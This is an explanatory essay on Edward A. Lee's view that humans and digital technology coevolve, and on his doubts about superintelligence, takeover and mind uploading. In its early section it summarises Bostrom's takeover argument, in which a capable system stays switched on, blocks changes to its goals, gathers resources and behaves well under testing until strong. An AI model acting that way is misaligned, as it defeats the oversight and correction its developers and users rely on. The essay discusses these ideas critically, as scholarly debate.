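# Edward A. Lee's argument that humans and machines coevolve, and his case against the singularity and machine takeover

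## Lee's two books and the predictions they dispute

Edward Ashford Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that people and digital technology evolve together, each shaping the other. He makes the case in two books for general readers, *Plato and the Nerd* (2017) and *The Coevolution* (2020), and in related essays and talks. He uses it to dispute several predictions about artificial intelligence (AI). One is that machines will improve themselves into a superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Another is takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity or make it superfluous. A third is mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer so that it goes on running there. Lee rejects some of these predictions more firmly than others, and he concedes more to the people who hold them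 than a quick reading suggests.

Lee came to the subject late. He began writing embedded software (programs that run inside other equipment) in the 1970s, worked at Bell Labs from 1979 to 1982 and joined the Berkeley faculty in 1986, according to his website. His research is on cyber-physical systems, which combine software and networks with physical machinery. By 2020 he had been programming for about 40 years. In an interview that year on the FUTURES Podcast, *Coevolution of Humans and Machines w/ Edward A. Lee*, he said he was a little embarrassed at how long he had thought his programs were the product of his own deliberate decisions. By then he had also joined digital humanism, a movement whose members want human values to guide the development of technology. It grew out of a workshop in Vienna in April 2019.

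### An explosion, a takeover and a copied mind

The argument for runaway machine intelligence goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good reasoned roughly like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
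2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could presumably design better ones still.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

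Good meant this hopefully, since he thought humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early. His argument depends mostly on step 3, which his definition does not guarantee. That step requires each gain in ability to be large enough to produce the next one, with no shortage of materials, experiments or money slowing the loop down.

Later writers called the explosion the singularity, a predicted point at which self-improving machines change the world faster than people can follow. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) found three elements in every careful account of it: superintelligence, acceleration and a break in human history. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts the first two but rejects the third. Eden also distinguished two scenarios that share the name and that journalists often confuse. In one, software becomes superintelligent and endangers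 people. In the other, people become superintelligent by merging with their technology, and overcome disease and aging.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, took up the dangerous scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014), much of which concerns the docility that Good had mentioned only as a proviso. Bostrom argued first that intelligence, meaning skill at reaching goals, varies independently of the goals themselves, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including one its makers specified badly. He then argued that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible (Bostrom's example) does better if it stays switched on, prevents anyone from changing its goal, becomes more capable and gathers resources. If it improved quickly enough, it might get so far ahead that no rival or government could stop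 it. Testing might give no warning, since a weak system has reason to behave well until it is strong. Bostrom concluded that a takeover, quite possibly ending in human extinction, is a plausible default outcome unless people first learn how to give such a system the right goals.

Eden reported that nearly all the serious writers on the singularity reject the film plot of a robot uprising. They worry instead that a machine could harm people who are in the way of its aim, out of indifference rather than malice.

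Lee names his opponents in his 2022 essay *Are We Losing Control?*. He lists, among current fears, the fear that AI will repeatedly improve itself until it becomes a superintelligence that "leaves humans in the dust", and he cites Bostrom, James Barrat (*Our Final Invention*, 2013) and Max Tegmark (*Life 3.0*, 2017). This is a fair summary of Good's argument, but it omits the step about goals, which Bostrom developed. Lee also said on the FUTURES Podcast that many of the "doomsday books" treat the matter as something like a war with an alien species. That description fits the films better than it fits Bostrom's argument, because his paperclip maker is not at war with anyone.

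Uploading belongs to the hopeful scenario. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and its proponents usually describe three stages: scan a brain in enough detail, turn the scan into a working model of its cells and connections, and run the model on a computer. The copy would remember the person's life and continue it. It could keep backups, run faster than a brain, and in principle never die. This assumes that a mind depends only on features of the brain that a computer can reproduce. Lee thinks nobody has good grounds for that assumption. In a May 2020 essay for Rorotoko, a website where authors introduce their books, he advised readers hoping for immortality to skip chapters 8 and 9 of *The Coevolution*, which "will pop your balloon".

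### What Lee contends in each book

Lee's summary on the *Plato and the Nerd* website says he wrote the book for "literate technologists and numerate humanists". The book is about the partnership between people and the technology they make, especially how engineers use models to build things that nobody had dreamed of. Part of it argues against enthusiasts who believe that everything in the physical world, including human thought, is a computation. Lee defines digital computation narrowly, as a process that works in discrete steps on finite, discrete data, as a Turing machine (Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer) does. He thinks there is only weak evidence that thought is such a process, and he considers it very unlikely that nature is limited to processes of this kind. He adds that people who try to reproduce human thinking in computers underestimate what computers could do. He writes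 that people and technology are coevolving and are more likely to complement each other than to compete.

That last point becomes the main subject of *The Coevolution*. In coevolution, two populations each shape the selection that acts on the other, and Lee's two are human culture and digital technology. He opposes the view that technology results from deliberate, top-down human design, and coins the term digital creationism for it. He asks readers to think of a running software process such as Wikipedia as a living digital being, since it reacts to its surroundings, maintains itself and leaves descendants. He says this is a metaphor that gives machines neither rights nor agency. In chapter 2 he describes how machines resemble living things, and in chapter 7 he argues that they will never resemble people because they are made of the wrong stuff. Lee cheerfully told Rorotoko readers that the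 two chapters conflict.

The second book mainly adds an account of how the partnership between people and machines might go. In chapter 13 Lee treats the harm that technology does as pathology, an illness within the partnership, whereas other writers see it as an attack by an enemy. In chapter 14 he claims that people and machines may be approaching obligate symbiosis, in which neither can survive without the other. Lee also changes his argument about minds. In the 2017 book he based his doubts about uploading partly on mathematics, but in the 2020 book, he said on the podcast, he avoided "all that" and simply tried to cast doubt on the idea that the information in a mind is digital.

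The shift was gradual. In September 2017, the month the first book appeared, Lee was already writing that software coevolves with culture and that Wikipedia has several features of a living thing. In *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?* (2018), a piece for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, he argued that software engineers have less control over their designs than they probably realize.

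MIT Press published both books. *Plato and the Nerd* came out as an e-book on September 29, 2017, and in paperback on October 9, 2018. *The Coevolution* followed as an e-book on March 25, 2020, and in hardcover on April 21. It is open access, and Lee pledged his royalties to the Wikimedia Foundation. In 2023 the Viennese publisher Mandelbaum published its chapters 13 and 14 in German as *Co-Evolution*, translated by Andreas Wirthensohn. Chapter 13, which is about what can go wrong, opens with a 1951 radio talk in which Turing expected thinking machines to overtake people before long and eventually take control.

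The German edition also has a foreword by Hannes Werthner, who helped to start the digital humanism initiative, and Ludger Hagedorn of Vienna's Institute for Human Sciences. They credit Lee as another of the initiative's founders and one of the first to sign its manifesto. They trace its first workshop to the idea that people should shape technology by human values rather than let technology shape them. That idea is in some tension with Lee's view that people and technology have always shaped each other, and that the process may produce people who differ greatly from people today.

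### What Lee grants and what he denies

Lee states his view on whether machines can surpass people most plainly in a September 3, 2017, essay on the Plato and the Nerd website. He replaces the question of whether AI will exceed human intelligence with an easier one, whether machines will exceed humans, and answers that they already have. He says they do so in strength and precision, but also in remembering, organizing and retrieving information, and that the list of such functions is growing. But he wrote that there was little reason "to date" to believe that machines would exceed people in every facet of intelligence.

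He gave two reasons for the doubt but qualified both. The first is that computers are digital and brains are not restricted to being so, though he conceded that nobody can say definitively whether human thinking uses that freedom. The second is that human cognition has millions of years of evolution behind it, which deliberate design is unlikely to match. Lee called the machines' disadvantage real "but probably temporary", because software evolves too. He therefore did not claim to have proved a limit on machine ability.

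It is also doubtful that the words "every facet" weaken Good's argument much. Good defined his machine as better than people at all intellectual activities, but the explosion uses only one of them, designing machines. A machine that was better than people at that could start the loop even if it remained poor at much else.

Lee (2024) conceded more in *Are We In Control?*, a textbook chapter he wrote after the arrival of ChatGPT. He suggested that language models may already have reached human-level intelligence, since people also reason from preconceptions and intuition and rarely produce anything truly new.

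He also grants that machines could take over. On the FUTURES Podcast he raised the fear that machines will stop needing people, and called this "certainly a possibility", since evolutionary processes are hard to predict, but "pretty unlikely", without giving a probability. He expected the existing partnership to be refined, with illnesses along the way, and found the human partners scarier than the machines because people deliberately build destructive technology. In the 2017 essay he says symbiosis is more likely than annihilation, provided that people concentrate on nurturing the mutual dependence of humans and machines. In the same passage he calls rapid coevolution extremely dangerous to individuals and expects whole careers to disappear.

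That leaves three things Lee denies. On the podcast, he was willing to suppose that the brain is a machine and the mind is information, but he denies that anyone has shown the brain to be a digital computer or the mind to be digital information. He uses the historian Yuval Noah Harari's word "dataism" for the belief that human thought is digital computation, and he regards it as a faith with rather weak evidence behind it.

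Lee is blunter about control. "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have", he wrote in *Are We Losing Control?* He compares developing technology to steering a car while the map keeps changing, and he asks whether "we" means all of humanity, the engineers of Silicon Valley, the investors or the politicians. He still thinks people can have some influence, because gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. He is milder in the 2024 chapter, where he gives a chaotic evolutionary process "a major role" and answers the question in the title with "not really".

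Lee argues that takeover is not the likely outcome because people and machines depend on each other. Machines need people to build, run and improve them, so changes in technology that badly harm people should tend to die out.

### Three arguments that can fail separately

These denials do not add up to a single case against the singularity. They need different evidence, and they support one another only weakly.

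If neuroscientists showed that thinking is digital computation, uploading would look possible in principle and dataism would no longer be a matter of faith. The finding would not undermine Lee's account of how technology develops, which comes from the history of software, or his point that machines depend on people. If they showed that thinking is not digital computation, a takeover would still be possible, because Bostrom's argument requires a system that is very good at reaching its goals, not one that thinks the way people do.

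Lee's denial that people control technology fits poorly with his forecast of symbiosis, because if nobody is in control, nobody can stop a dangerous development either. Lee saw this, and told his Rorotoko readers that people who fear losing control of AI "will not be reassured" to hear that they never had it. The denial does support the forecast in one way, since the evolutionary picture supplies the mechanism by which harmful changes should die out. If technology turned out to come from top-down design, Lee would lose that mechanism, though he could still point out that machines cannot yet do without people. The forecast would lose its main support if machines learned to maintain and improve themselves, but his other two denials would stand.

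The mathematician David Mumford accepts only part of Lee's argument. In *AIs and Humans with Agency*, Mumford (2026) takes Lee's fundamental point to be that people depend on machines, and would be back in the Dark Ages if the machines suddenly disappeared. He agrees, and he describes new AI products in terms of coevolution himself. But he also holds that brains and AI systems have to solve the same problems, under a common theory of computation that either silicon or brain tissue can carry out. Lee doubts something close to this. Nor does human dependence on machines reassure Mumford. He writes that "nightmare possibilities" of robots out of control begin to loom once AIs join human programmers in writing their own updates.

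## Whether a human mind can run as a computer program

Mumford's view that silicon and brain tissue can carry out the same computations is common among computer scientists. Lee said on the FUTURES Podcast that when he raises the question, colleagues remind him that they all learned about the universal Turing machine, but he thinks they misread its name.

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols one step at a time, following a fixed list of rules. Turing proved that one such machine, called a universal Turing machine, can imitate any other, given a description of the other's rules. This is why the same laptop can run a chess program and a spreadsheet. But a universal Turing machine is universal only among Turing machines. Even if the brain is a machine, as Lee is willing to suppose, it might be another kind, and nobody has invented a universal machine that imitates those.

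### Lee's argument against uploading

Put together, the versions of the argument that Lee gave in 2017 and 2020 go roughly like this:

1. Digital computers are Turing machines. They take discrete steps on finite, discrete data.
2. A universal Turing machine can imitate any Turing machine, but not necessarily any physical process.
3. Physical processes, including those in the brain, need not be discrete. So a mind may contain information that no finite string of bits captures.
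4. Every real channel has some noise, and a noisy channel can carry only a finite number of bits in a given time.
5. Uploading sends a mind through such a channel, so it works only if a finite number of bits can represent the whole mind.
6. No experiment could refute the assumption that a finite number of bits is enough, because every measurement is a noisy channel too.
7. So the belief that uploading is possible is a faith (dataism) and not a scientific hypothesis.

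*A free mind cannot be digitally transferred* (2022) starts from the same requirement as Lee's step 5, but its conclusion depends on a separate proof that no algorithmic machine can be free.

The mathematics behind step 2 is sound. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so in principle someone could put them all in a numbered list. Suppose a function takes a whole number n and returns no if the nth program returns yes when given n, and returns yes otherwise. This function differs from every program on the list for at least one input, so no program computes it. There are vastly more functions like this than programs. According to a student's reading notes on the 2017 book, *[P&N] Chapter 9* (2018), Lee asks why nature would be limited to the smallest kind of infinity.

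That is a reasonable question, but it doesn't show that any brain computes one of the extra functions. In his September 2017 essay on the Plato and the Nerd website, Lee concluded that processes like those in the brain are "very likely capable of functions" that no computer, as people now conceive of computers, can replicate. The counting argument doesn't support "very likely", because although most functions have no program, as far as anyone knows most of them have no physical device that computes them either.

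Step 3 is harder to settle. The student's notes mention the Planck length, a distance so small that measuring anything below it might take enough energy to create a black hole. So experiments may never show whether space is continuous. Lee defends the step by Occam's razor, arguing that models with continuous quantities explain the physical world more simply than models without them. The student wonders whether "continuous" and "discrete" are just features of models, and Lee has said something close to this. Edgar Daylight, who writes about the history of computing, quotes a 2012 talk in which Lee endorsed the engineer Hermann Kopetz's principle that many properties engineers ascribe to a system are really properties of their model of it. By that standard, continuous equations are worth using because they are simple, but their simplicity is only weak evidence that brains are continuous.

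Dataists have evidence of their own, mainly that neurons fire in discrete pulses. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in the 1940s that neurons carry out logical operations. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam developed the idea that different materials could realize the same mental processes, so silicon that carried out the same logic would reproduce the thinking. Lee replied on the podcast that this account leaves out the timing of the pulses, which neuroscientists know to be important. He is right about timing, but a computer can also record times, to any finite precision its designers choose. Whether some finite precision is enough depends on noise.

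### Noise in the scanner and in the brain

Claude Shannon published the theorem behind step 4 in 1948, while at Bell Labs. For a channel with the simplest kind of random noise, it gives the highest rate at which information can get through reliably:

C = B log2(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies that the channel passes) in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. If the bandwidth is 1,000 Hz and the signal is 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, the capacity is about 9,967 bits per second, because the base-2 logarithm of 1,001 is about 9.967.

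The signal in this example can vary continuously, through infinitely many values. But a channel with this bandwidth carries only 2,000 independent values a second, and the noise blurs each of them so much that a receiver gets the equivalent of about 32 distinct levels. With no noise at all the capacity would be infinite, which is why step 4 needs the premise that every real channel has some. In 80 years the example channel would deliver about 3 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. (This only illustrates the formula. Nobody knows how many such channels, or what precision, a brain scan would need.)

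Lee is right that a scanner can send only finite information out of a brain, but that information could still include everything the mind uses. Neurons also affect one another through noisy signals, so the rest of the brain can't reliably use detail finer than that noise. Such detail might still tip a close decision, but only as chance would. If that is how brains work, a copy that recorded the finite part and supplied its own randomness could behave just as the original does. It wouldn't make all the same choices, because tiny differences can grow, but the original might not repeat its own choices either if it could live the same day twice.

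The philosopher Jonathan Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) responds to Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that brains are too complex for any computer to model. The reply also applies to much of Lee's argument. Simon grants for the sake of argument that no model could predict all the hard choices of a particular person. But nobody could do that for a particular artificial neural network either without knowing its exact parameters, and a model might still be a good example of human-level intelligence. Simon compares it to the music people made with the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine. The machine couldn't capture all the fine timing of a human drummer, but what people made with it was still music. This argument makes a stronger case for building an intelligent machine than for a person living on inside one, and Simon leaves open whether a person could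 survive the change.

Lee had an answer to at least part of this in 2017. According to *[P&N] Chapter 9*, he held that anyone who equates emulating a thing in "arbitrarily fine detail" with achieving it must also deny any meaningful difference between the rational numbers (fractions) and a continuum. His essay *Are Real Numbers Real* suggests a further reply, that a mind could have detail no measurement will ever reach. The essay discusses Émile Borel's "know-it-all number", whose digits would encode the answers to every yes-or-no question. Lee borrows Immanuel Kant's distinction between a thing in itself and the thing as it appears to people, and argues that whether the number could ever be known has no bearing on whether it exists.

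This reply allows that a finite copy may leave something out, but only something that makes no difference anyone could reliably detect, including in what the person says and does. Someone could still care about the missing part, for instance because they think consciousness depends on it, but Shannon's theorem gives no reason to think that it does.

Step 6 is also a problem for Lee, because if no experiment could show that a mind contains more than finite information, no experiment could support his side. He can fairly call dataism unproven, but he has no better evidence for the opposite view. He also said on the podcast that if a company sold uploading as a product, nobody except perhaps the customer could know whether it had worked. That may be true, but it would be equally true of a flawless copy in some non-digital material. It is the old problem of how anyone knows that other people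 have minds, which has little to do with whether the copy is digital.

### The reception of *Plato and the Nerd*

Few people seem to have tested this argument in print. The endorsements on Lee's website for the book come from three fellow academics, Janos Sztipanovits, Schahram Dustdar and Thomas Henzinger. They praise the book's clarity and wit and the usefulness of having an engineer write for the public, but they don't examine the mathematics. The few independent reviews are informal.

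Daylight welcomed Lee's rejection of digital physics, the idea that the physical world is equivalent to software, but wrote that post before reading the book and after months of correspondence with Lee. Daylight followed it with two more posts, one of them titled "Penrose et al.", presumably after Roger Penrose, the physicist who argues that human understanding goes beyond computation. A March 2019 review on the blog Top of the List Reviews gave the book three stars out of five. The reviewer, who has an old degree in computer engineering, felt ill-prepared for it, because very basic explanations often led straight into college-level mathematics. (Listening to it as an audiobook did not help.)

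### Genes and bodies

Lee has two further arguments that need no mathematics. One is against what he calls the DNA fallacy, the idea that a person must be digital because DNA is digital and encodes a person. He estimates that human DNA holds about two gigabytes of information. That is roughly right, since a cell has about 6 billion pairs of DNA letters at two bits each, or 1.5 gigabytes. But DNA does nothing without a living cell. Biologists who hope to recreate the woolly mammoth plan to splice its DNA into an elephant's cell and implant the cell in an elephant's womb. Lee says the cell, the womb and the mother all carry information too. He describes himself as part of a chemical process that has continued without a break for about four billion years and could have carried vastly more than two gigabytes.

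This is a good answer to the fallacy. It is weaker against uploading, because uploaders want to scan a finished brain and don't expect to find memories in the genes. And "vastly more than two gigabytes" can still be finite. Shannon's theorem, as Lee uses it, implies that a noisy process delivers only a finite amount of information, even in four billion years.

The other argument is from embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on the body as well as the brain. Lee takes it from the developmental psychologist Esther Thelen, who held that the mind is the interaction between the brain and its environment, not something inside the brain. If Thelen was right, a perfect scan of a brain would miss part of the mind. An uploader would also have to supply a body and surroundings, and a simulated body would have to sustain the same interaction. This makes uploading harder and may change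 who the copy becomes, but it doesn't prove that a computer can't run a human mind.

Lee also said that AI would have to interact with the physical world much more than it did in 2020 to reach human level, and that this would make it less digital and less algorithmic. His evidence was that software was advancing quickly while robots were not. Robots that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars folded towels very slowly, and self-driving cars seemed to have stalled.

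Progress on driverless cars is no longer stalled. By late 2025, Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week in American cities, and its own analysis found that its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. But in December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Lee was right that the messy physical world is hard for these machines, but they have learned to drive well enough for a large commercial service while running on ordinary digital computers, which counts against his guess that such machines would have to become less digital.

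Robots that handle objects have also advanced well beyond folding towels on a bench. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots using its π0.5 model to clean up kitchens and bedrooms they had never been in, though they still made frequent mistakes.

### What Lee changed his mind about

In 2017, Lee saw "scant reason" to expect machines to surpass people in everything, and his first argument was that computers are digital. By 2020 he was giving more weight to the mind's dependence on a body. He wrote in his Rorotoko essay that, to the extent that human minds depend on having a body, AIs "will never be like us", then added that the machines were acquiring bodies.

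Language models shifted his view further. In a 2023 conference interview with Barbara Steffen (Lee and Steffen, *Let's Talk AI with Edward A. Lee*), he said that "we certainly do" have AIs that exceed human capabilities, and gave ChatGPT's breadth of knowledge as an example. He was amazed that logical reasoning had emerged from systems trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and thought that the human brain might also be fundamentally a prediction engine. By then he was also suggesting that language models may already have reached human-level intelligence.

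Lee developed the idea in a Vienna talk in November 2023, *Rational Machines?*. He compared the mistakes of three successive OpenAI models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, to those of a 4-year-old, a 15-year-old and a graduate student. He said that GPT-4 does arithmetic by predicting tokens, not by using the computer's arithmetic hardware or any algebra software, and that the algorithms underneath are "incidental".

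This weakens one of his earlier arguments. On the podcast, he said that people are not algorithmic and pointed out that they find algorithms hard to follow. But GPT-4 was also bad at following long calculations step by step, even though it ran entirely on digital computers. A system can be algorithmic and still follow algorithms poorly, so people's difficulty with them is weak evidence about how brains work.

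His later view implies that digital machines can do much of what he had once thought might need something more, and he seems to accept this. It doesn't imply that the brain is digital, since two different mechanisms can do the same job. In 2023 he called the body the key difference between ChatGPT and human cognition, but he expected even that to change "rather quickly", with robots becoming extremely adept at handling things. In the Vienna slides he still predicted that "true AI" would come from systems that combine computing with physical processes or with people, not from software alone.

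### Superintelligence without a copied mind

If Lee's argument against uploading is sound, and minds contain something no finite string of bits can hold, people who hope to live on in a computer would have a serious problem. The worry about superintelligence would remain, since a machine can outdo people without being a copy of anyone.

The argument also allows for non-digital machines. The philosopher David Chalmers made this point in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), in reply to Penrose and others who deny that the brain runs an algorithm. If the brain relies on a physical process that algorithms can't reproduce, engineers might build artificial systems that use the same process. An intelligence explosion wouldn't have to involve digital computers. Non-digital machines wouldn't make uploading possible, however, because a scanner would still have to copy a particular mind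 through a noisy channel, whatever the copy was made of.

Lee's premises imply a limit on superintelligence only if some ability that matters for outdoing people depends on the non-digital part of the brain. Lee doesn't try to show that any does, and his remarks on language models suggest that at least reasoning and programming do not. Simon adds that even if computation has limits, some computational systems might still do better than people at a wide range of tasks that bring power. People have limits too, and they still gained power over chimpanzees.

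Lee would probably agree with much of this. In the 2017 essay he cited the writer Kevin Kelly's view that the intelligences now emerging are distinctly nonhuman. Some of the differences Lee lists also favor the machines. People can copy software perfectly and send it anywhere at the speed of light, as he told Rorotoko readers, and no biological being can travel like that.

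## Whether technology evolves or is designed, and what reviewers made of the idea

Easy copying also matters to Lee's account of where software comes from, in which software engineers are "agents of mutation" in a Darwinian process. They make mostly small changes to existing programs, and the culture around them largely determines which of the changed programs spread. Most people assume instead that somebody designed the software. *Are We Losing Control?* describes digital creationism as a strong form of this assumption, in which every aspect of a technology results from an intentional human decision.

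Hardly anyone believes in digital creationism as Lee defines it, and it is easy to refute. An engineer can think that people design software and still admit that much of any program is old, accidental or copied from a colleague. The important question is how much deliberate design remains once those parts are excluded.

### Variation, inheritance and selection in software

Evolution by natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring inherit the variations, and that some variations lead to more offspring than others. Lee finds all three conditions in software.

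The variation comes mainly from recombination. On the FUTURES Podcast, Lee said that no working programmer starts with a blank page. Programmers take code from GitHub (a site where people share programs) and Stack Overflow (where they answer one another's questions), add libraries of ready-made code, and write a rather small part of the result themselves. Lee's word for the chunks of code they recombine is "codeome", modeled on "genome".

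In software, inheritance happens when a new program becomes part of a library or programming tool that later programmers build with. Those programmers also pick up habits, because programming languages encourage certain ways of thinking, and editing tools suggest code and flag errors as they type. Lee said that machines were already teaching people to program, and that such tools had made him orders of magnitude more productive than ten years earlier.

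Lee also claims that the tools affect the outcome more than all of the engineers' deliberate decisions do. He doesn't explain how anyone could measure this, and people made decisions about the tools too. His favorite comparison has the same problem. He likens a programmer proud of a program to a shopper who is proud of a bag of groceries and forgets the farmers, the roads and the store. But farmers and grocers also make decisions, so the comparison shows that many people share control over the result, not that nobody has any.

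Most programs do not survive selection. Lee said that most of his own are in backup storage and will never run again. To explain why a few survive, he borrows an example from the French philosopher Émile-Auguste Chartier, known as Alain, who wrote in 1908 that builders copy every Breton fishing boat from another boat. A very bad boat sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it. Alain concluded that it is really the sea that fashions the boats.

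Lee suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook in this way more than its engineers did. He says there were thousands of programs much like Facebook, and most went extinct. He told Rorotoko readers that success depends less on technical excellence than on the ability to "go viral", and that a program that gets people addicted spreads very well.

Unlike the boats, which can't change the sea, a company like Facebook can change the conditions in which its product competes. It bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, while both were growing quickly.

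Lee answers the objection that programmers change code on purpose, whereas mutations are random, by pointing out that biological variation doesn't come only from random mutation. Viruses sometimes carry DNA from one microbe into another, much as a programmer moves working code from one program to another. He also cites endosymbiosis, a theory that the biologist Lynn Margulis made respectable. In Lee's simplified account, one bacterium swallowed another and kept it as a working part instead of digesting it. Biologists think that mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy, began this way. The closest equivalent in software is probably a program that contains another whole program, such as a desktop chat application with a web browser inside it.

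Lee overstates the biology a little. He said that antibiotic resistance evolves much too quickly for random mutation to explain, but the bacteria that cause tuberculosis become resistant almost entirely by mutation. His comparison with viruses works for recombination, but a programmer, unlike a virus, usually has some idea of what the borrowed code will do. Software can still evolve when programmers have this foresight, because selection works on variations whatever their source, but foresight makes a big difference to how much control people have.

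### Machines as living things

Lee doesn't claim that the idea is new. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace it to the English writer Samuel Butler, who published a letter called "Darwin Among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*. Butler drew very different forecasts from the idea that machines evolve. In the 1863 letter, he wrote that people were creating their own successors. In an 1865 letter, he instead described machines as extensions of the human body that helped people to evolve. In the novel *Erewhon* (1872), he had humans and machines evolving together, driven by the market, but now feared that the machines were parasites and that people would degenerate.

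The historian George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997) takes its title and outlook from Butler's letter. Lee first met the idea in Dyson's later book *Turing's Cathedral*, which describes a visit to a Google data center where people looked after machines that were also looking after people. Lee got the idea of technology as a living thing from Kevin Kelly, who calls the whole of technology the "technium" and counts it as a seventh kingdom of life. Lee thinks this is too broad, since Kelly's examples include a musical instrument. Lee holds that life is a process, so an instrument can't be alive, but a running program might be.

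Lee's favorite living digital being is Wikipedia. It has run since 2001, when it started on one server, and none of the original servers is still in use, much as a person outlives most of the cells they were born with. It responds to signals from the network, and electricity is its nourishment. Its software detects vandalism, which Lee counts as self-repair, and computer-controlled air conditioning keeps its servers at a steady temperature. Many other wikis run on software that programmers wrote for Wikipedia, so Lee can call them its descendants. In 2017 he wrote that Wikipedia dreams, because it updates its search index in the background.

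Some of these parallels are better than others. Any refrigerator keeps a steady temperature, and a new wiki needs a person to install it. (Lee says that machines reproduce "mostly with our help, for now".)

Lee's own "wrong stuff" counterargument in chapter 7 rests on embodied cognition, as Ahlness explains in *Edward Ashford Lee. The Coevolution* (2021). It conflicts less with the lifelike machines of chapter 2 than Lee suggests. He said on the podcast that being alive and being conscious are emphatically different, citing garden plants as an example. A program could be alive in chapter 2's sense without having anything like a human mind.

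Lee intends the metaphor to stop people from thinking of technology as passive tools. He compares software to gut bacteria, which he says can make people crave the foods that the bacteria thrive on. Biologists have proposed this, but the evidence in humans is thin. The process requires no intent, because bacteria that cause useful cravings do better. Lee thinks that social media creates cravings in a similar way. His example in 2020 was Donald Trump, whom Twitter made so angry that he was demanding orders to restrain the company. The influence went in both directions, so Lee expects that people can intervene at many points, not only when engineers design the technology.

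### Dennett's internet and the question of control

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted much of Lee's view about culture but not about computers. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argued that culture evolves through memes, Richard Dawkins's word for ideas and habits that people copy from one another. But he treated digital technology as a standard case of the opposite, which he called top-down intelligent design. In an elevator controller, for instance, an engineer has provided for every contingency. Dennett also said that people had intelligently designed the internet for a practical purpose, since it descends from the Arpanet, a network that the Pentagon agency ARPA funded to help military research.

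Lee answered in *top down intelligent design*, a post on the Plato and the Nerd website. He accepted Dennett's example of the elevator but called it a rather simple system. He wrote that ARPA paid for a few of the internet's protocols (the rules by which computers exchange data), and that even those emerged from many failed experiments. ARPA, he argued, had little to do with web pages, search engines or YouTube.

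This is a good answer to the claim that somebody designed the internet as a whole. It works less well against the claim that people designed its parts, because designers can build what they want without foreseeing how others will use it.

Lee also concedes in the post that computer research is a mix of intelligent design and evolution, and he describes programming as partly design and partly husbandry, like the breeding of wheat, cows and dogs. He insists that this "facilitated evolution" is still evolution. He says predators also facilitate evolution by killing off other species, and he cites Andrew Parker's theory that the first eyes made predation possible and so set off the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago.

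He is probably right that it is still evolution, but people can partly control some kinds of evolution. By deciding which dogs mate, breeders have produced dogs that herd sheep and dogs small enough to fit in a handbag, but also bulldogs that struggle to breathe, which nobody wanted.

Whether technology evolves or is designed depends a lot on who does the selecting. Lee's main example of predation in software is the browser wars. Starting around 1995, Microsoft built Internet Explorer into Windows at no extra charge, in what Lee calls a deliberate attempt to kill off competing browsers. One company was deliberately doing much of the selecting. But its power didn't last. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022, and its current browser, Edge, uses code from Google's Chromium project. Microsoft seems to have been in control for a few years, but over a few decades the history looks more like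 the evolution Lee describes.

The same question now applies to AI. Training the most capable models costs so much that only a handful of companies do it. Each company chooses the data, decides what behavior to reward, and can discard a model before anyone outside sees it, so the process is closer to dog breeding than to the sea's selection of boats in Alain's example.

The companies' control is limited, partly because they don't design a model's abilities one at a time. Lee wrote in the same post that people design the structure of a deep learning program but that its behavior "evolves". The word is loose here, since training usually adjusts a single network in small steps toward a target that people have set. He later pointed out that ChatGPT's abilities surprised even experts. Competition also limits the companies' control. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2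 because it feared misuse. Two young researchers released a replica in August, and OpenAI released the original in November.

No single company, then, decides what AI will become. But this doesn't prove Lee's claim that "we never had control", because a few companies acting together, or the governments that could regulate them, have more influence over which models exist than anyone had over fishing boats. They may not agree to use that influence, though, and Lee has good reason to ask who "we" are.

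### What Lee wants regulators to do

Lee thinks digital creationism leads to bad laws. If harm comes from unethical decisions, it makes sense to constrain the people who develop and sell technology. But Lee thinks harm comes mostly from a technology's success at spreading, so he wants laws that also address how people use it and that use incentives and penalties to nudge the whole process.

Lee's suggestions include laws to educate the public, serious school courses on technology and culture, and perhaps stronger laws against libel and hate speech. One of his examples is Pokémon GO. Its maker, Niantic, said the game had no advertising, but businesses paid to have its creatures appear nearby and draw in customers. Lee thinks people who knew this would better understand Niantic's privacy policy.

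He expects less from other popular remedies. Teaching ethics to engineers won't prevent bad outcomes, because they can happen even if every engineer behaves well. Breaking up monopolies might make things worse by speeding up mutation. He doesn't trust human oversight much either. A law could require a person to approve every decision by an autonomous weapon, but machines are already very good at influencing people, so the person wouldn't necessarily help.

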